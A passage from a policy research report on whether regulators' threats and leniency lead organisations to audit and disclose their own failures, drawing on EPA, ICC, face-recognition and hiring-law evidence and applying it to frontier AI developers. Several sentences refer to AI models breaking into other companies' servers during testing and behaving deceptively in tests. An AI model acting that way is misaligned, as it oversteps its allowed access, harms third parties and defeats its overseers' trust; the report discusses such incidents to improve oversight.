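In Stafford's model, regulators sort facilities into a trusted group and a targeted group that they inspect more often. A targeted facility can sometimes move to the trusted group by disclosing an accidental spill. It can therefore benefit from disclosing its accidents while it keeps polluting deliberately, because fewer inspections make that pollution less likely to be found. If the regulator rewards disclosure more, targeted facilities in the model audit and disclose more, but facilities overall probably do less to control pollution.

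### Fewer inspections for those who confess

Disclosing a violation can work as a red herring only if regulators then inspect the facility less. The EPA has always avoided promising this. In 1986, when it was still only encouraging audits, it said that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Some of its staff told Toffel and Short that a disclosure made them more suspicious. One inspector reasoned that a facility that made mistakes in one area was probably making them in others.

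In practice, though, companies that disclosed their own violations got fewer inspections. Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that had disclosed with more than 19,000 similar ones that hadn't, and found that inspections under the Clean Air Act fell by 17% after disclosure. Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed in 2001 were less likely to be inspected in 2002.

The two studies disagree about which facilities benefited. Toffel and Short found a 23% drop in inspections for facilities with clean records and no drop for those with recent violations. Stafford found that facilities with good records benefited less than those with poor ones, as the red herring theory would predict.

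The results may differ partly because the studies measured changes in the chance of inspection differently. In Stafford's data, 95% of facilities had a good record, mostly because nobody had inspected them. If a facility has almost no chance of being inspected, cutting that chance by a quarter lowers it by very few percentage points. Toffel and Short measured proportional changes, and they compared facilities with the same recent history of inspections. The two studies also cover different laws and different lengths of time, so regulators' behavior may have differed too.

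Perhaps most importantly, a company deciding whether to confess could not have known any of this in advance. Companies have only a weak incentive to confess if they learn about the reward from academic papers published years later.

### Whether self-policing companies improve

Confessions to small violations would still be valuable if the companies that made them then behaved better. The EPA hoped they would, because a company that uses the Audit Policy is supposed to keep checking itself.

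Toffel and Short tested this with the same matched facilities. Each discloser was in the same industry as its matches and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before it disclosed. Toffel and Short counted accidental toxic releases, such as those from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that had to report toxic releases.

Accidental releases fell by 20% at the facilities that had disclosed, relative to the others. The average had been 1.7 a year, so that is roughly one fewer accident every three years. Accidents are a better measure than violations here, because inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations whether or not the plant has improved, though facilities do report their own accidents.

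Most of the improvement was at facilities with clean records, where accidents fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, accidents fell by 7%, too small a drop to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups is also somewhat uncertain, because a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time even if both had responded alike.

Matching also can't rule out that these facilities had already decided to improve. A new plant manager might order an audit, report what it found and replace the old tanks in the same year. Toffel and Short checked that accidents had followed similar trends at both sets of facilities during the two years before, which is some reassurance, but that check would miss a new manager who arrived in the year of the disclosure. By the time they published in 2011, they were fairly confident that disclosers had improved and had earned their lighter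 treatment.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promise to police themselves. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that watching companies works better than warning them. In her data on hundreds of industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003, surveillance improved compliance among companies that audited themselves, but those that began policing themselves only after the EPA had threatened to punish them did not improve.

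Short thinks that coercion makes companies treat self-policing as a contest with the regulator and weakens their desire to do the right thing. James Salzman, a law professor who had been an environmental manager at the consumer products company S.C. Johnson, said that an audit needs the support of senior managers, who are less likely to give it "at gunpoint". Another possible explanation is that the EPA threatens the companies it trusts least, and these might not have improved however the agency treated them.

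Either way, the finding qualifies *Coerced Confessions*. Enforcement pressure led to more disclosures, but some of the companies that disclosed under an explicit threat seem to have changed little else. A regulator that judged its threats by the number of disclosures would overrate them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### Announced audits and press releases

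All these studies face the problem that regulators choose whom to inspect and companies choose whether to confess. A randomised trial avoids it. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports one covering more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where some of the money for building roads often went missing. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but in randomly chosen villages the chance was raised to 100%. The working paper makes clear that the treatment was the announcement of this increase.

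Olken measured the theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with engineers' independent estimates of what the road should have cost. Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points, which more than justified the cost of the audits. This is strong evidence that people behave better when they know somebody will check.

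Olken also tested getting more villagers to help monitor the projects, which had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because villagers notice when they haven't been paid but few can tell how much gravel is under a road. It worked only where villagers had little chance to leave the monitoring to others and local elites could not take control of it.

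*Regulation by Shaming*, a 2020 article by the economist Matthew Johnson, examines press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law. The agency had begun issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Johnson compared what happened after penalties just above that amount with what happened after penalties just below it, since the employers were otherwise much alike and the agency publicised only the cases above it. Other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries after the agency publicised a violation.

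The press release wasn't about these other employers, so it can't have punished them. They may have feared being next or been reminded that inspectors were active. They may also have learned of a hazard they hadn't considered. Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure is ambiguous in the same way. Johnson studied publicity that accompanied an inspection and a fine, so the study can't show the effect of publicity alone.

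A study of company accounts is closer to the case of one developer's disclosure prompting another's. Pfarrer and colleagues followed more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, during which 170 voluntarily corrected earnings they had misreported. Companies were more likely to make corrections in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to in response to formal regulatory sanctions.

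The apparent conflict with *Coerced Confessions* may arise because the Audit Policy offers a reduced fine to companies that confess. Without such an offer, sanctions could easily make companies keep quiet, as the theory predicts. Pfarrer and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence that peers can prompt disclosure than that regulators can't. But here too, some companies may simply have learned from a competitor's mistake.

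### Applying this to AI developers

The EPA's letters to the steel mills were threatening because its inspectors could visit a plant and find the violation themselves. AI developers have less to fear from inspections of this kind. But Olken's trial suggests that the small number of frontier developers is an advantage. The EPA could not inspect 631,000 hazardous waste facilities every year, whereas an agency with the right powers and enough skilled staff could audit every frontier developer. This would raise the chance of an audit to 100%, as Olken did, and the agency would not need to guess which companies to audit.

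Even an audit that is certain to happen might miss things. The engineers in Indonesia could dig into a road and estimate what it should have cost, because there is a known way to build one. An auditor reading hundreds of millions of test transcripts has no comparable benchmark for how many failures to expect, so outside monitors of AI may sometimes resemble the villagers, who could see that a road existed but not what had gone into it.

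The environmental rules were also fairly clear. A company had either notified the authorities about its batteries or not, so it knew what to look for and what it would be admitting. But a developer whose model behaves deceptively in a test may not have broken any rule. If a regulator offered AI developers leniency on the EPA's terms, it might receive many reports of late filings and incomplete documentation and very few of dangerous behaviour by models. To avoid this, it could reduce penalties more for serious failures, or at least not exclude them from leniency, and judge the scheme by what developers disclosed rather than how often.

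The exclusion of repeat violations would be a particular problem for AI developers, though it makes sense for a factory that keeps spilling the same chemical. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly is likely to find several versions of the same failure, perhaps months apart. Anthropic announced three break-ins in July 2026 and found a fourth in August. Under a rule like the EPA's, the first three might have disqualified the fourth from the discount. A developer that foresaw this would have a reason to stop searching after its first announcement.

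Short and Toffel's work suggests that outsiders should keep watching a developer after it discloses a failure. But the theory is that developers need some relief from scrutiny as a reward for coming forward. Both aims can be met if the relief applies to penalties for the disclosed failure and not to later inspections. The EPA's official position was close to this, though in practice its inspectors also visited less often.

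The finding that companies with poor records gained little from self-policing is harder to apply to AI developers. Regulators could sort chemical plants using years of inspection and violation records. No AI developer has a record like that, so a regulator would have little evidence for deciding how far to trust each one's audits. Researchers also could not easily find out later whether the regulator had decided well. Toffel and Short needed thousands of similar plants to detect a 20% fall in accidents, and there are only a few frontier developers, which differ from each other in many ways.

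The two studies with the strongest designs are the least relevant to self-auditing. Olken measured missing money and Johnson measured safety violations and injuries, but neither measured whether anyone had started to check their own work. A village official who expects an auditor can steal less, and an employer who reads about a neighbour's fine can put a guard on a machine, without either of them searching for past failures. A developer whose model has already broken into another company's servers can't undo the break-in by behaving better from now on, and may not know about it unless the developer looks.

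## The International Criminal Court: do outside examinations start national investigations?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has to give national authorities the first chance to investigate, whereas the regulators in the studies above didn't have to let a company investigate itself first. The ICC's cases since 2002 show what governments do when an outsider may take over only if they fail.

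### How the court decides whether to step in

Before any full investigation, the Prosecutor conducts a preliminary examination, in which staff review complaints, public reports and governments' answers. They first discard complaints plainly outside the court's remit. They then check whether the court has jurisdiction over the alleged crimes, then whether national authorities are already dealing with them and whether they are grave enough. Last, they consider whether an investigation would go against the interests of justice. Unless a member state or the UN Security Council referred the matter, the Prosecutor also needs the judges' permission to investigate. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for any of these steps.

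Under the complementarity rule in Article 17 of the statute, whether the court can take a case depends partly on what national authorities are doing or have done about it. The International Law Association's *Complementarity in International Criminal Law* (2022) describes complementarity as a rule for deciding which court has priority when more than one could hear the same case. The rule also applies to cases that a state has already dealt with genuinely. The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had the opposite rule and could take cases away from national courts. States chose differently for the ICC mainly to protect their sovereignty. The statute doesn't oblige its members to prosecute anyone, but they can keep the court out of a case by genuinely dealing with it themselves.

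The judges apply Article 17 in two steps. They first ask whether the state is doing anything about the case. If it isn't, the ICC can proceed, however good the state's courts are. If it is, they ask whether the state is unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely. A state is unwilling if it is shielding the suspect. It is also unwilling if it delays without good reason, or runs proceedings that lack independence, in a way that is inconsistent with intending to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it can't obtain the suspect or the evidence. An honest investigation that ends without charges can pass the second step.

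The first step becomes more demanding once the Prosecutor has named suspects, because the state must then be investigating the same person for substantially the same conduct. In 2011 Kenya tried to stop the cases against six prominent Kenyans accused over the violence that followed its 2007 election. The government pointed to a new constitution and to reforms of the courts and police, but the judges rejected the challenge because the government had not shown that it was investigating those six people. In 2013, by contrast, the judges accepted Libya's challenge and left Abdullah al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief, to the Libyan courts, which were already prosecuting him for much the same crimes.

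A state has two main opportunities to object. Within a month of hearing about a new investigation, it can ask the Prosecutor to leave the matter to its own authorities, and the Prosecutor must do so unless the judges decide otherwise. A state can't make this request if the Security Council referred the matter. It can later challenge a particular case, normally only once and before the trial starts.

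### From a legal rule to a threat

Officials at the court soon began to see complementarity as a way to encourage national trials, an approach known as positive complementarity. In 2004 the first Prosecutor, Luis Moreno Ocampo, told diplomats that his office would encourage national proceedings instead of competing with them. According to the International Law Association, early documents proposed help that included training, advice and shared evidence. The statute explicitly provides for only some of this help. For example, Article 93 allows the court to share evidence with a state that asks for it and has already begun to investigate.

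In 2008 William Burke-White, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed "proactive complementarity", in which the court would deliberately use governments' wish to keep it out. In *Proactive Complementarity (Revisited)*, he still considers the threat of prosecution the court's most powerful tool for starting national trials, more powerful than offering help. By then the court had 17 situations under investigation and had indicted more than fifty people. He thinks this record makes the threat more believable, but also says that the court can't prosecute all the cases it already has. A government aware of this backlog might reasonably conclude that the court is unlikely to investigate it.

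In 2024 the Prosecutor's office adopted a two-track policy. Human Rights Watch's *Two Tracks One Destination* (2024) explains that the office supports national authorities on one track and stays ready to investigate on the other. This is close to Braithwaite's idea of persuasion with a penalty in reserve. The policy treats the two tracks as mutually reinforcing, but they can conflict. If the office helps a government open an investigation that produces no results, the government can cite that investigation as a reason for the court to stay out.

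### Do prosecutions increase?

Dancy and Montal (2017), in *Unintended Positive Complementarity*, tested whether countries prosecute more of their own officials once the ICC is investigating there. From a database of human rights cases, they counted the prosecutions of state agents, such as soldiers and police officers, in each African country each year. They used a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, and controlled for civil war and government repression. ICC investigations were associated with more domestic prosecutions. The result was the same when they used only data from 1999 onward, and changed very little when they added countries outside Africa.

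The prosecutions could concern crimes other than those that had brought in the ICC. Dancy and Montal argue that prosecutions increase because a government under investigation wants to look willing to enforce the law, and local lawyers and human rights groups take advantage of this to bring their own cases. In Uganda, for example, a legal aid organisation recorded more cases after the ICC investigation began. The increase is "unintended" because the government only wanted to improve its image.

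The finding is encouraging, but it is based on only a few countries. By the end of 2016 the ICC had opened investigations in only eight African states, and five of those governments had invited it in, often hoping that it would pursue their enemies. Governments that invite a court may already be more inclined to hold trials. The study is also better evidence about outside investigations that have begun than about the threat of one. Dancy and Montal expected the effect to come from full investigations, though they accept that preliminary examinations have helped in some countries, including Colombia.

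*Complementarity in the Line of Fire* (2013), Sarah Nouwen's study of Uganda and Sudan, found that both governments built institutions they could show to the ICC but tried very few people. Sudan set up a special court for Darfur in June 2005, within days of the Prosecutor opening an investigation there, and used it mostly for minor cases. Uganda created a war crimes division of its High Court in 2008, but the division did not convict a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army, the rebel group that the ICC's investigation focused on, until 2024.

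Nouwen's explanation, quoted by Dancy and Montal, is that the ICC does not reduce "the often insuperable loyalty costs that domestic proceedings would incur". A president who puts generals on trial may lose the army's support, which could be worse than anything the ICC might do.

The two studies are compatible because Dancy and Montal's count includes cases that don't threaten powerful people, such as the trial of a police officer for beating a prisoner, whereas Nouwen looked for trials of the people responsible for the wars. Outside pressure may increase the number of trials while leaving the powerful mostly alone, much as the EPA's Audit Policy led companies to disclose thousands of violations that mostly involved paperwork.

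### Four countries compared

Human Rights Watch's *Pressure Point* (2018) studies preliminary examinations. Its researchers interviewed officials, judges, activists, journalists and diplomats about four countries, and spoke to the Prosecutor's staff.

| Country | Officials' concern about an ICC investigation | National proceedings by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | The president wanted the country to look capable of investigating | Investigation complete, trial ordered but not begun |
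| Colombia | Prosecutors hardly believed it would happen | Many convictions of soldiers, very few cases against senior officers |
| Georgia | Faded once governments saw they couldn't steer the court against Russia or their opponents | Investigations abandoned; the ICC opened its own in 2016 |
| United Kingdom | Officials were confident it would not happen | Special investigative teams, no prosecutions |

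Guinea was the only one of the four countries where the preliminary examination came before the national investigation. The other three were already investigating when the Prosecutor opened or reopened an examination, so it could at most keep those investigations going. Human Rights Watch thinks it may have done so in Britain, where many people wanted to shut down the inquiries into abuses by British troops in Iraq.

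Human Rights Watch concludes that the Prosecutor is most useful as a "sword of Damocles", a threat that hangs over a government. The table is consistent with this, but Guinea also had other advantages. The alleged crimes came from one episode, so the Prosecutor could list the steps still needed, which was much harder for Colombia's decades of war. ICC staff visited Guinea often, and victims' groups and UN officials were pressing for the same thing. Four countries are too few to tell which of these mattered most. Human Rights Watch also chose countries where national justice had seemed possible, so the average country under examination probably did worse.

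Nelson Camilo Sanchez-Leon, a law professor with more than a decade of research and advocacy in Colombia, criticized the report in *From the Sword of Damocles to Acupuncture Needles* (Sanchez-Leon, 2018). Sanchez-Leon asked, among other things, why it ignored the Prosecutor's effect on Colombia's peace agreement. Human Rights Watch replied in Justice in Conflict's *Response* (2018) that it had kept to one kind of crime because the alleged crimes in Colombia were so extensive. Omitting the peace agreement mattered because most of Colombia's later progress against senior officers came through a court that the agreement created.

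### Guinea from massacre to pardon

On 28 September 2009, security forces stormed an opposition rally at a stadium in Conakry, the capital of Guinea. A UN-mandated commission found that at least 156 people died and that the attackers raped more than 100 women, according to Africanews' *Guinean court acquits police colonel in 2009 stadium massacre case* (2026). Moussa Dadis Camara, an army captain who had taken power in a coup, ruled the country at the time. A trial seemed unlikely, because Guinea had a history of what the Coalition for the ICC's *Guinea, towards the organization of the trial of the massacres* (2022) calls total impunity for human rights violations.

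The Prosecutor announced a preliminary examination in October. A week later Guinea's foreign minister travelled to The Hague and told the deputy prosecutor that the country's justice system was "able and willing" to handle the investigation, according to Wayamo's *Guinea comes under International Criminal Court jurisdiction*. That phrase is close to the wording of Article 17. The Guinean authorities opened an investigation in February 2010.

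The Guinean investigation took nearly eight years. During that time, the Prosecutor's staff kept returning to Conakry, met victims' associations that were taking part in the case, gave interviews to local media and named specific steps the judges still had to take. According to the ICC's own account, the office repeatedly told Guinea it was ready to seek permission for an investigation if national efforts failed. The Guinean judges finished in late 2017 and sent the case for trial, but no trial followed. *ICC mission arrives in Guinea ahead of 2009 massacre trial* reports that President Alpha Condé, Camara's elected successor, had repeatedly promised one.

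In September 2021 Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew Condé. In July 2022 Doumbouya ordered the trial to begin before the massacre's 13th anniversary. The government chose the anniversary itself because Karim Khan, then the Prosecutor, wanted to attend, according to *Guinea trial to start on anniversary of 2009 massacre*. Khan counted the trip as his office's 21st visit to Guinea. He signed an agreement with Doumbouya on continued cooperation and closed the preliminary examination the next day, reserving the right to reconsider if circumstances changed significantly.

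On 31 July 2024 the court convicted Camara and seven others of crimes against humanity and sentenced Camara to 20 years in prison. Few countries have convicted a former ruler of such crimes in their own courts, and the ICC had not needed to try anybody.

Much of this was later undone. Doumbouya pardoned Camara in March 2025 on health grounds, and Camara now lives in Morocco, according to Africa Guinee's *Procès du 28 septembre*. Tamara Aburamadan, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, wrote in allAfrica's *Un ex-ministre, condamné dans l'affaire du massacre du stade, décède en prison* (2026) that the pardon was incompatible with Guinea's obligations under international law. Two of the other convicted men died in early 2026 while the appeals were pending. In July a court acquitted Colonel Bienvenu Lamah, a defendant in a second trial, and prosecutors and victims appealed. RFI's *17 ans après le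 massacre du 28-Septembre, les ONG réclament procès* (2026) reported that the appeals still had no timetable when victims' groups marked the anniversary in September 2026.

The ICC's deputy prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, had visited in April to press for the appeals to finish within a reasonable time. allAfrica's *Au pays, le procureur adjoint de la CPI presse le pouvoir* quotes Niang describing a cooperative relationship that had to remain vigilant. He was still talking about cooperation more than a year after the most prominent defendant was pardoned, although the pardon looks like a significant change of circumstances.

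The threat very probably started Guinea's investigation. The minister's trip came within a week of the announcement, and Guinea did not usually investigate such crimes. But no trial opened for more than twelve years, and by then Guinea had a new military ruler who had his own reasons to want international approval and whose regime was not on trial. The Prosecutor gave up much of the office's leverage by closing the examination when the trial opened instead of waiting for the appeals.

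### Shams, delays and second-guessing

The most serious objection to complementarity is that a government can keep the ICC away by only appearing to investigate. It can open files and interview a few witnesses with no intention of charging anyone. The same-person, same-conduct test is meant to prevent this, but a preliminary examination usually comes before the Prosecutor has named suspects. At that stage, the judges can only compare the government's work with cases the Prosecutor might bring, and Human Rights Watch points out that a wide range of national activity could be enough to block the court.

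As a result, a government can do enough to keep the ICC from stepping in but too little to deliver justice. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Georgia, which fought a war with Russia in August 2008. The ICC did not open an investigation until January 2016, when the evidence was more than seven years old.

Long examinations also weaken the threat of investigation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the Prosecutor is serious, and that a serious Prosecutor would have a 20% chance of opening an investigation each year. After five years without one, the government should put the chance that the Prosecutor is serious at about 25%. After 17 years, the length of Colombia's examination, it should be about 2%. These figures are invented, but they are consistent with evidence from Colombia, where officials told Human Rights Watch that the Prosecutor's approach had never convinced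 them that an investigation was a serious prospect.

Human Rights Watch wants the Prosecutor to finish the early legal analysis faster, publish the steps that each government has to take, and be more willing to confront governments that don't take them. It doesn't propose a fixed time limit, because some countries need longer than others to start proceedings. Publishing the steps should slow the threat's loss of credibility, since a government that sees the Prosecutor checking its progress has some evidence that the Prosecutor might still investigate.

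Other critics worry that the court will intervene too readily. Article 17 lets it review even a decision not to prosecute, so foreign judges could call a government's honest choice a cover-up. Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas is a hard case. It set up a special court, the JEP, where guerrillas and soldiers avoid prison if they tell the truth and accept responsibility. In November 2026 the JEP sentenced five army commanders over the killing or disappearance of 35 people, many of whom the army had passed off as guerrillas killed in combat. Infobae's *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reports that the sentences are five to six years of work such as rebuilding roads and searching for missing people. Defendants who refuse to cooperate with the JEP face up to 20 years in prison.

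These are light penalties for murder, and an outsider could call them shielding, but they are also leniency in the economists' sense, and they produced information that ordinary prosecutions had not. The five commanders' statements helped searchers recover 77 bodies. In 2018, Human Rights Watch had found very little progress against senior officers. By July 2026, eight retired generals had admitted their part in such killings, according to Infobae's *JEP remitió a la justicia internacional el caso contra siete exmiembros* (2026). The ICC was only partly responsible, since the defendants were responding to the choice Colombia gave them between confession and prison.

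The Prosecutor has so far accepted Colombia's choice. The office closed its examination in 2021, and in early 2026 its staff reviewed the JEP's first sentences and praised the JEP's progress, according to El Espectador's *Lo que dijo la CPI sobre el Acuerdo de Paz*. The Prosecutor also closed the examination of Britain, in 2020. British inquiries into the Iraq allegations had led to no prosecutions, but the office could not show that the authorities had shielded suspects. On this record, the ICC seems more likely to defer too much than to overrule governments that acted in good faith.

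Colombia also shows how people inside a country can use the court. Abelardo de la Espriella won the presidency in 2026 after proposing to abolish the JEP. In July, before the handover, the JEP sent its first final sentences to the ICC Prosecutor's office, and a senior JEP judge warned that failing to fund the penalties would leave war crimes unpunished and make Colombia responsible under international law. On the day he left office, President Gustavo Petro asked the ICC to reopen its examination (Bermúdez Liévano, 2026, *Why did Petro, just before stepping down, seize the ICC?*).

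### What carries over to companies

The best-supported condition for an effective threat is that the insider believes the outsider will take over. Officials in Britain and prosecutors in Colombia didn't believe this, and the examinations had less influence there than in Guinea. The takeover must also be unwelcome. Some Kenyan members of parliament openly preferred a trial in The Hague to one in Kenya, and the governments that invited the ICC to investigate their own rebels wanted it to take over.

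The evidence for published standards and domestic allies is weaker, because it comes largely from Guinea, which had both. Deadlines have a mixed record. The anniversary helped in Guinea, but only because Doumbouya had chosen to meet it. In 2008 a Kenyan commission of inquiry put the names of leading suspects in a sealed envelope, to go to the ICC if Kenya didn't set up a special tribunal in time. Parliament voted the tribunal down in February 2009, the envelope went to the Prosecutor that July, and the ICC opened its investigation the next year. A deadline is useful even when the insider fails to act, because outsiders know when to stop waiting.

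The ICC is only a partial model for a similar arrangement with AI developers. It lets states investigate first largely because they are sovereign and would not have joined otherwise. Companies are not sovereign, but a regulator might still let a company investigate first because its staff know the systems and can search the records quickly. The regulator can withdraw this privilege if the company uses it badly. It could also take over an investigation more easily than the ICC, which has no police force and depends on governments for arrests and much of its evidence.

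A state can also separate the investigator from the suspect. Colombia's army committed the killings, and judges outside the army heard the cases. In a company, the engineers, lawyers and internal auditors all ultimately answer to the same board, so the company is much more literally investigating itself. The closest equivalent among the ICC's cases is Sudan, where the government investigated crimes by its own forces and allies while still in power, and the results were among the worst.

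Searching old test logs for a break-in by an AI model threatens far fewer careers than putting a general on trial, so it should usually damage loyalty less. The damage would be greater if the search led to an executive who had approved a dangerous test or ignored a warning. The ICC's record suggests that a company's investigation of itself would be most likely to stall at that point, and that an outsider should look there first.

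This also makes Article 17 awkward to copy for companies. It treats a lack of independence as one sign that an investigation is a sham, and a company's investigation of itself is never independent. A test of whether a company's investigation is genuine would need evidence that doesn't depend on who ran it, such as whether outsiders who repeat part of the search find the same failures.

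## Measured studies of AI companies under scrutiny with little or no penalty

One of the first studies of how AI companies respond to public criticism began with an outside test of three commercial programs that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the programs on photographs of African and European parliamentarians and found far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. That December they sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, which risked bad publicity but not a fine. The New York Times reported the results the following February.

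Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first test had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first test | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
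| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results, and IBM did so in 66 days. The new versions improved most on darker-skinned women, the group on which the earlier versions had done worst.

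This comparison comes close to separating the effect of fear from the effect of learning. Amazon and Kairos could read about the problem in the news, but only the other three companies had been publicly named. The named companies did better, which suggests that exposure matters as well as information. However, nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either could have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies also had more information, because they received error rates for their own products.

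Even if naming caused the improvement, lower error does not prove that a company audited itself. Buolamwini and Gebru had already found the failure, so a company could fix it by training on more varied photographs, without asking what else might be wrong with its products. An internal audit would have looked for failures that nobody had reported, for instance in software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. When the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019, some were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two Asian or African-American faces than two white ones. NIST tested most of the industry, so this result does not show whether the three named companies had the problem, but publicity about one kind of bias had clearly not led the industry to remove a closely related one.

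IBM tested its own software on a similar set of photographs it had built and reported an error of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. Much of the gap probably arose because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Even an honest self-check can leave out the hard cases in this way. Raji and Buolamwini could see the difference because they had their own test and could buy access to the product. Outsiders can't check a developer's old test logs this way, because access to them isn't for sale.

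### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using automated software to help choose among job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects members of one group by the highest rate for any group. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. But the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

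Few employers published audits or notices to candidates at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices.

Eighteen of the 391 employers posted an audit, which is less than 5%, but the rate of compliance could be anywhere from that figure to 100% because nobody knows how many of the 391 had to post one. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posted nothing may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter has the final say. It may also have paid for an audit and withheld it because it disliked the result,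 or it may simply be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

The audits that employers did post are probably unrepresentative too. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators often suspect discrimination. Perhaps most hiring software does score that high, but an employer whose auditor finds a low ratio has good reason to drop the software or decide that the law doesn't apply after all. Publishing the ratio would give rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500. Coors faced the same problem when it examined its brewery, although it did so voluntarily and the law is supposed to require these employers to audit.

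In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes its verdict that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

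If the Comptroller's staff were right about all 17, the department caught about 6% of the violations at companies it had reviewed. At that rate, it could not reach the 11% threshold from the earlier hypothetical example even if it reviewed every employer in the city. The 17 were only possible violations, because the Comptroller's staff also had to guess which employers the law covered. Still, the threat was so weak that the small number of posted audits is weak evidence of what employers would do if they expected a competent inspection.

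The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised to improve. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such software affects employees, rather than enforcement of the existing law. If enforcement becomes stricter, someone could recheck the same 391 employers. A large increase in posted audits would be fairly good evidence that the threat had worked, unless the city had also changed which software the law covers.

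### The 2023 commitments and a late report

Frontier developers have faced even weaker pressure, because most of their safety promises have been voluntary. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These included having insiders and outsiders test their models before release and protecting their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

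*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 participating companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure public disclosure and are much weaker evidence of what companies did. They also can't show what the commitments changed, because there are no scores from before 2023 and no comparison with similar companies that made no commitments.

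Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had accepted at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google had said that the March version was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

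The parliamentarians could tell from public dates when the document appeared, but not how well Google had tested the model. Such public criticism gives a company a reason to publish on time, but a thin report published on release day would have attracted less criticism than a thorough one published in April. The letter also came months after the document, so it can't have caused Google to write it, though it may have made later delays more embarrassing.

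### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is the closest frontier developers have come to jointly promising to audit themselves.

The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. First, each company promises "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the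 board receives all the reports.

This is much like the Three Lines Model with an external auditor added. The internal team's job also has more to do with the 2026 break-ins than the finance and compliance work in OpenAI's job posting for an audit leader.

The accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", as reported in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

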